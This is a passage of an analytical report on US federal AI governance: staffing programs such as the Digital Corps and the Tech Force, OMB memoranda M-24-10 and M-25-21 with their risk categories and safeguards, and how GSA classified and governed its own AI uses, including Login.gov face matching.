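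The 10% figure is one recruiter's estimate, made a few months into the cuts, and it is probably too low. The Digital Corps' 2024 class had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Two years later, 71 fellows graduated, and 87% of them were staying on in full-time government jobs, according to Kuang's *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026). Most of these graduates must have started in 2024. If the class had the share of AI and AI-enabling jobs that the task force had planned, about 46 of the 71 graduates held one. They alone would make up nearly a fifth of the surge's 250 recruits.

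This calculation is rough and doesn't rule out heavy losses elsewhere. Kuang, who directs the Digital Corps, did not mention the 2025 firings, so some graduates may have lost their jobs and got them back. Brookings found it unclear how many of the new AI staff the government had lost. The slowdown in recruitment is clearer. Agencies advertised 318 jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

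### The fellowships and the U.S. Tech Force

Both GSA fellowships survived. The 2026 graduates of the Digital Corps, its largest class so far, had worked at 21 agencies, and three of them redesigned FedRAMP's website and marketplace. Scott Kupor, Trump's OPM director, told the graduates that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The Presidential Innovation Fellows program shrank. On April 23, 2026, GSA announced a class of 17 fellows at ten agencies, half as many fellows as the task force had expected for 2024. Their projects include AI tools to speed up infrastructure permits and AI training for staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

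Seventeen fellows are few compared with the almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees who left the government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

The administration's main response was the U.S. Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years. According to OPM, Kupor told Fox Business that the government needed the right people to modernize "along with this AI development". Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported that he said the program differed from earlier ones because agencies would hire its members directly.

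Much of the method was the same, though. OPM assessed candidates centrally and in March 2026 gave agencies shared lists of software and data engineers to hire from, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). Pooled hiring for data scientists had worked this way in 2024. Newhouse noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026) that the Biden administration had also used joint job postings and technology recruiting programs.

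The Tech Force started slowly. By May 2026 it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had begun work. Kupor blamed a "heavyweight process" of federal hiring rules, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the number at work reached about 60 in June and "just about 500" in November, half the original goal. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote in an August post that federal law's preference for veterans had made hiring for the program difficult, and he spent some time on administrative leave because of the post. OPM said it would still reach 1,000.

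The Tech Force recruited five hundred engineers in eleven months, about twice as many people as the surge hired in its first year. It also counts only engineers who have started work, a stricter measure than the surge's "AI and AI-enabling" hires. Trump's program has done better on recruiting, but its members come for two years, and OPM did not build in the permanent job that the Digital Corps offers at the end. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give them a quicker route to one.

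## The memorandum M-24-10 and how GSA applied it

On March 28, 2024, the deadline set by EO 14110, OMB issued M-24-10 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memorandum applied to nearly every executive agency, including independent regulators that Biden's order had left out. It covered AI that agencies built, bought or already used, but not national security systems or most research.

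Young, then OMB's director, relied on two statutes as well as the order. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB could make an agency switch its AI off. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a published reply to comments, cited both statutes and the office's general authority over government information technology. This legal basis beyond the order probably helps explain why M-24-10 stayed in force for ten weeks after Trump revoked the order.

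### Officers, boards and inventories

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would coordinate and promote its use of AI and manage the risks. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. Each of the two dozen major agencies, including GSA, also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year.

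The compliance plans that the AI in Government Act required were due by late September 2024, 180 days after the memorandum. Major agencies had a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, a deadline that fell six days before Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum.

OMB also expanded the yearly public inventories of AI uses. From 2024, agencies had to mark the uses that could affect people's rights or safety and report how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department had to publish totals but did not have to list each use. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) gave agencies detailed instructions on August 14, four months before their inventories were due.

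### Which AI counted as risky

OMB reserved its special safeguards for two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, and that decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights or privacy, their equal opportunities in areas such as jobs and housing, or their access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

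Young did not define "principal basis", and the phrase is open to interpretation. If a caseworker reads an applicant's file along with an AI-generated risk score, for example, the score might influence the decision without being a principal basis for it.

An appendix addressed much of this problem by listing 14 kinds of use that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting. Medical uses appeared on both lists. The safety list also included controlling power grids and moving vehicles, and the rights list included forecasting crime, screening job applicants and deciding who can get government benefits. The presumption applied if the agency used AI "to control or significantly influence" the outcome. The caseworker's risk score would therefore be presumed rights-impacting if it concerned eligibility for a critical benefit, and an agency that disagreed had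 to justify excluding it.

Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list instead, or tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB declined because a system's risk depends heavily on how an agency uses it. For a similar reason, it rejected using FedRAMP to check compliance. Testing a text summarizer on news articles would reveal little about how well it handles applications for veterans' benefits. OMB also refused to ban any uses, although commenters had asked it to prohibit some, including predictive policing and emotion recognition.

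### The safeguards, applied to a benefits login

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use of AI, or stop using the AI. OMB had proposed an August 1 deadline but postponed it after many commenters called it too aggressive.

A federal benefits website might require applicants to upload a driver's license and a selfie to get in, and use software to compare the two faces. The rights-impacting list covers this almost word for word, since it includes using biometrics to allow or deny access to systems for getting benefits. The software also fits the definition if a failed match is enough to keep someone out. All 15 practices would then apply.

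| Practice | Applies to | What the agency would do at the login |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both categories | Document the purpose, expected benefit, risks and quality of the data |
| Real-world testing | Both categories | Try the software with the phones and ID cards that applicants use |
| Independent evaluation | Both categories | Have officials who did not develop the system review the evidence |
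| Ongoing monitoring | Both categories | Watch for falling accuracy and attempts to fool the software |
| Regular risk review | Both categories | Review and retest at least yearly and after significant changes |
| Mitigation of new risks | Both categories | Fix problems as they appear, or stop using the software |
| Staff training | Both categories | Teach staff to interpret a failed match and not simply trust it |
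| Human oversight | Both categories | Decide which rejections the software may not make alone |
| Public notice | Both categories | Tell applicants about the AI and describe it in plain language |
| Fairness assessment | Rights-impacting only | Compare error rates across demographic groups and reduce harmful gaps |
| Public consultation | Rights-impacting only | Ask affected groups about the design and use of the system |
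| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting only | Keep checking for unequal results after launch |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Rights-impacting only | Tell rejected applicants that AI was involved and whom to contact |
| Human review and remedy | Rights-impacting only | Let a rejected applicant appeal to a person |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting only | Offer a human alternative to the face match where practicable |

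If a vendor refused to share its code or data, the agency could run test photos through the software and study the results. An agency was not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. It also had to stop using AI for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

The opt-out had an exception for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. That exception would be hard to claim for face matching, because it lets honest applicants in as well as stopping impostors. Young also noted that other federal guidance on biometric identity checks might require an opt-out anyway.

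An agency had three ways to avoid or postpone the practices:

- Its chief AI officer could determine that a listed use did not meet the definition. At the login, this might be reasonable if staff decided every failed match themselves from other evidence.
- The officer could waive a practice if following it would increase risks to rights or safety overall, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer could also waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. An agency without staff to check identities by hand might have argued hardship.
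- OMB could give the agency up to one more year. The agency had to apply before October 15, 2024, explain why it could not comply in time, and describe how it was limiting the risks. OMB would not renew an extension.

The officer needed a written risk assessment of the particular system to make a determination or grant a waiver, and could not delegate the decision. The agency had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

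### How GSA classed and governed its own AI

GSA runs a service much like the one in the example, Login.gov, which other agencies use to verify the identities of people visiting their websites. Its face matching was already in operation. GSA's *AI use case inventory*, last updated on December 16, 2024, classed the face matching as rights-impacting, which was clearly correct under OMB's list. GSA described it as both a convenient way for users to prove who they are and a protection against fraud, which supports a narrow reading of the opt-out exception.

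GSA marked its Solicitation Review Tool as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. The tool scans agencies' solicitations for information technology and predicts whether each one contains required compliance language. Agencies check the predictions, and GSA reviews a random sample by hand every month. A mistake might leave a faulty solicitation uncorrected, but the tool does not decide whether anyone gets a service.

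A retired tool for evaluating vendors' proposals is harder to classify. GSA also marked it "neither," although such software could influence which company wins a contract. No heading in the definition clearly covers government contracts, so GSA's answer was defensible. Most uses in the inventory were less consequential, such as forecasts of air travel purchases and a chatbot for IT problems. GSA had retired seven of them, and only six had reached the implementation stage.

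On June 7, 2024, GSA issued directive 2185.1A, which set its internal rules for complying with M-24-10 and replaced the interim chatbot policy of 2023. GSA described the resulting system in its September 2024 compliance plan. The deputy administrator chaired an AI Governance Board, with the chief AI officer as co-chair and 18 other senior officials or their designees as members. The chief AI officer also chaired an AI Safety Team, which sat below the board and included a representative from each member's office.

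When an office proposed a use of AI, the chief AI officer assigned a member of the Safety Team as the proposal's steward. The steward had to summarize it in their own words and present it to the rest of the team. This was a sensible rule because it required at least one reviewer to understand the proposal. The team assessed the risks of every use, and the board made the final decision on any that could affect rights or safety.

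By September 2024, GSA had granted no waivers and had written no criteria of its own for granting them. It was still evaluating ways to monitor generative AI continuously and working on its capacity to monitor how AI systems behave. The inventory's web page listed Login.gov as rights-impacting but had no column for safeguards, so visitors couldn't tell from the page whether GSA had tested it for bias.

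### What agencies reported

The consolidated list released in December 2024 contained 1,757 AI uses from 37 agencies, up from 710 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Agencies had marked 227 as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, and 145 of those belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 2,133 AI uses from 41 agencies as of January 23, 2025, with 351 marked as risky. GSA accounted for 24 of the uses and one of those marked as risky, Login.gov.

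The increase of 124 risky uses equals the Justice Department's total, so Justice had probably filed late. On January 15, Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, named the four agencies that accounted for half of all reported uses. Justice's 240 uses would have put it second, but it was not one of the four, which also suggests that it filed late.

Martorana reported that as of December 16, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their risky uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing the result or opting out. If Justice did file late, these figures exclude more than a third of the risky uses in the January count, including much of the government's AI for law enforcement.

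OMB gave agencies more time for 206 uses, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. If all of these were among the 227 risky uses in the December list, about nine in ten risky uses missed the deadline for at least one practice. Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", a phrase that suggests fewer than 206.

Completion rates could still be high, because a use needed an extension if it was missing just one practice. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and the mitigation of emerging risks. In deciding on extension requests, OMB considered whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical government work. It seems to have treated December 1 more as a date for showing progress than as a cutoff.

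### The chief AI officer's two jobs

M-24-10 made the same official responsible for promoting AI and for deciding when to waive the memorandum's safeguards. That official could also carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system, since OMB required only that the reviewer had not been directly involved in developing it. An official whose success depends on getting AI into use has a reason to be lenient in both waivers and evaluations.

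Commenters on the draft warned that the officers would have too much discretion over waivers. They suggested publishing waiver requests, reviewing waivers periodically, setting time limits or abolishing waivers. OMB responded by requiring the officers to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification.

This reply addresses secrecy better than it addresses the conflict of interest. Publication makes a bad waiver more embarrassing, but the officer who granted it also judges whether it is still valid. OMB could have given the decision to someone with no responsibility for promoting AI. GSA partly addressed the conflict by requiring the board's approval as well as the officer's. In the first year, though, waivers probably mattered less than extensions, which only OMB could grant.

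### What M-25-21 changed

On April 3, 2025, Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum kept much of the structure, including chief AI officers, governance boards, compliance plans, public inventories and waivers on the same grounds. The chief AI officer still had both jobs. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described the new approach as more flexible and driven by the agencies.

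Vought, Trump's OMB director, cut the 15 practices to seven: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, human review with a chance to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. Independent review remained as part of the impact assessment. Agencies no longer had to offer an opt-out, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, or test whether the AI performed differently across demographic groups. They still had to describe any data on legally protected groups and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination.

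Under M-25-21, an applicant rejected at the benefits login would still have access to human review "when appropriate", but the agency would not have to offer another way to prove identity or tell the applicant that software had made the match. The agency could also miss a higher error rate for one group, because M-25-21 does not specifically require it to look for one.

Vought merged the two risk categories into "high-impact AI", which again meant AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. The new list of presumed uses still includes biometric access to benefits systems, but the presumption now applies only when AI is a principal basis for a decision. Under M-24-10, significant influence was enough. The caseworker's risk score could now fall outside the safeguards without anyone having to justify an exemption. An appropriate agency official can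 also exclude a listed use from the category by sending the chief AI officer written documentation. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

Vought also gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place, four months after the longest extensions under M-24-10 would have run out.

The 2025 inventory contained about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies deemed 445 of them high-impact. The share of risky uses fell from about 16% to 12%, partly because NASA reported more of its research, which raised its count from 18 uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the share would have been about 14%.

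Agencies also ruled out 110 uses that OMB's list presumed to be high-impact, often because the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said it would be much clearer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. These criticisms also apply to Biden's definition, which used the same phrase, but his broader list partly made up for this weakness. Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed the high-impact label, though some of these changes may have been honest corrections.

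### GSA under the new rules

Agencies' new compliance plans and AI strategies were due by September 30, 2025. GSA published both, while FedScoop could find neither for nine of the major agencies. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) sorts GSA's AI uses into three tiers by how integrated, complex and important each one is.

GSA replaced its 2024 directive with 2185.1B on November 4, 2025. The new directive made the EDGE Board, an existing data governance body, the main AI governance board, according to GSA (2025). The Safety Team could decide on most uses itself, but systems intended for regular operation also needed the chief AI officer's approval. High-impact uses still went to the board. The directive let the chief AI officer issue waivers "in coordination with relevant officials" and did not mention the board approval that GSA had described in 2024. GSA also told employees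 to report unregistered or high-impact AI if they believed the person responsible had failed to do so.

GSA signed another version, 2185.1C, on March 11, 2026, to account for a later OMB memorandum (GSA, 2026). By October, GSA had adopted the administration's "superintelligence" vocabulary and listed an "SI Governance Board" and an "SI Oversight Committee". The committee manages proposed uses and develops the method for scoring their risks, as the Safety Team did, so it is probably the same group under a new name.

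GSA's 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, has 49 entries, about twice as many as the year before. Of these, 17 are deployed. The number of uses is higher than the number of entries, because GSA reports common commercial products separately. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed this on the grounds that listing every instance had become impracticable. A single entry also covers all "Tier 1" uses, in which staff explore AI tools with non-sensitive information.

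The Solicitation Review Tool and Login.gov's face matching are still in use. GSA now describes Login.gov's AI in more detail, including scans of identity documents and checks that a selfie shows a live person. But the web table no longer has a column for risk, so it doesn't show whether GSA considers any of its AI high-impact.
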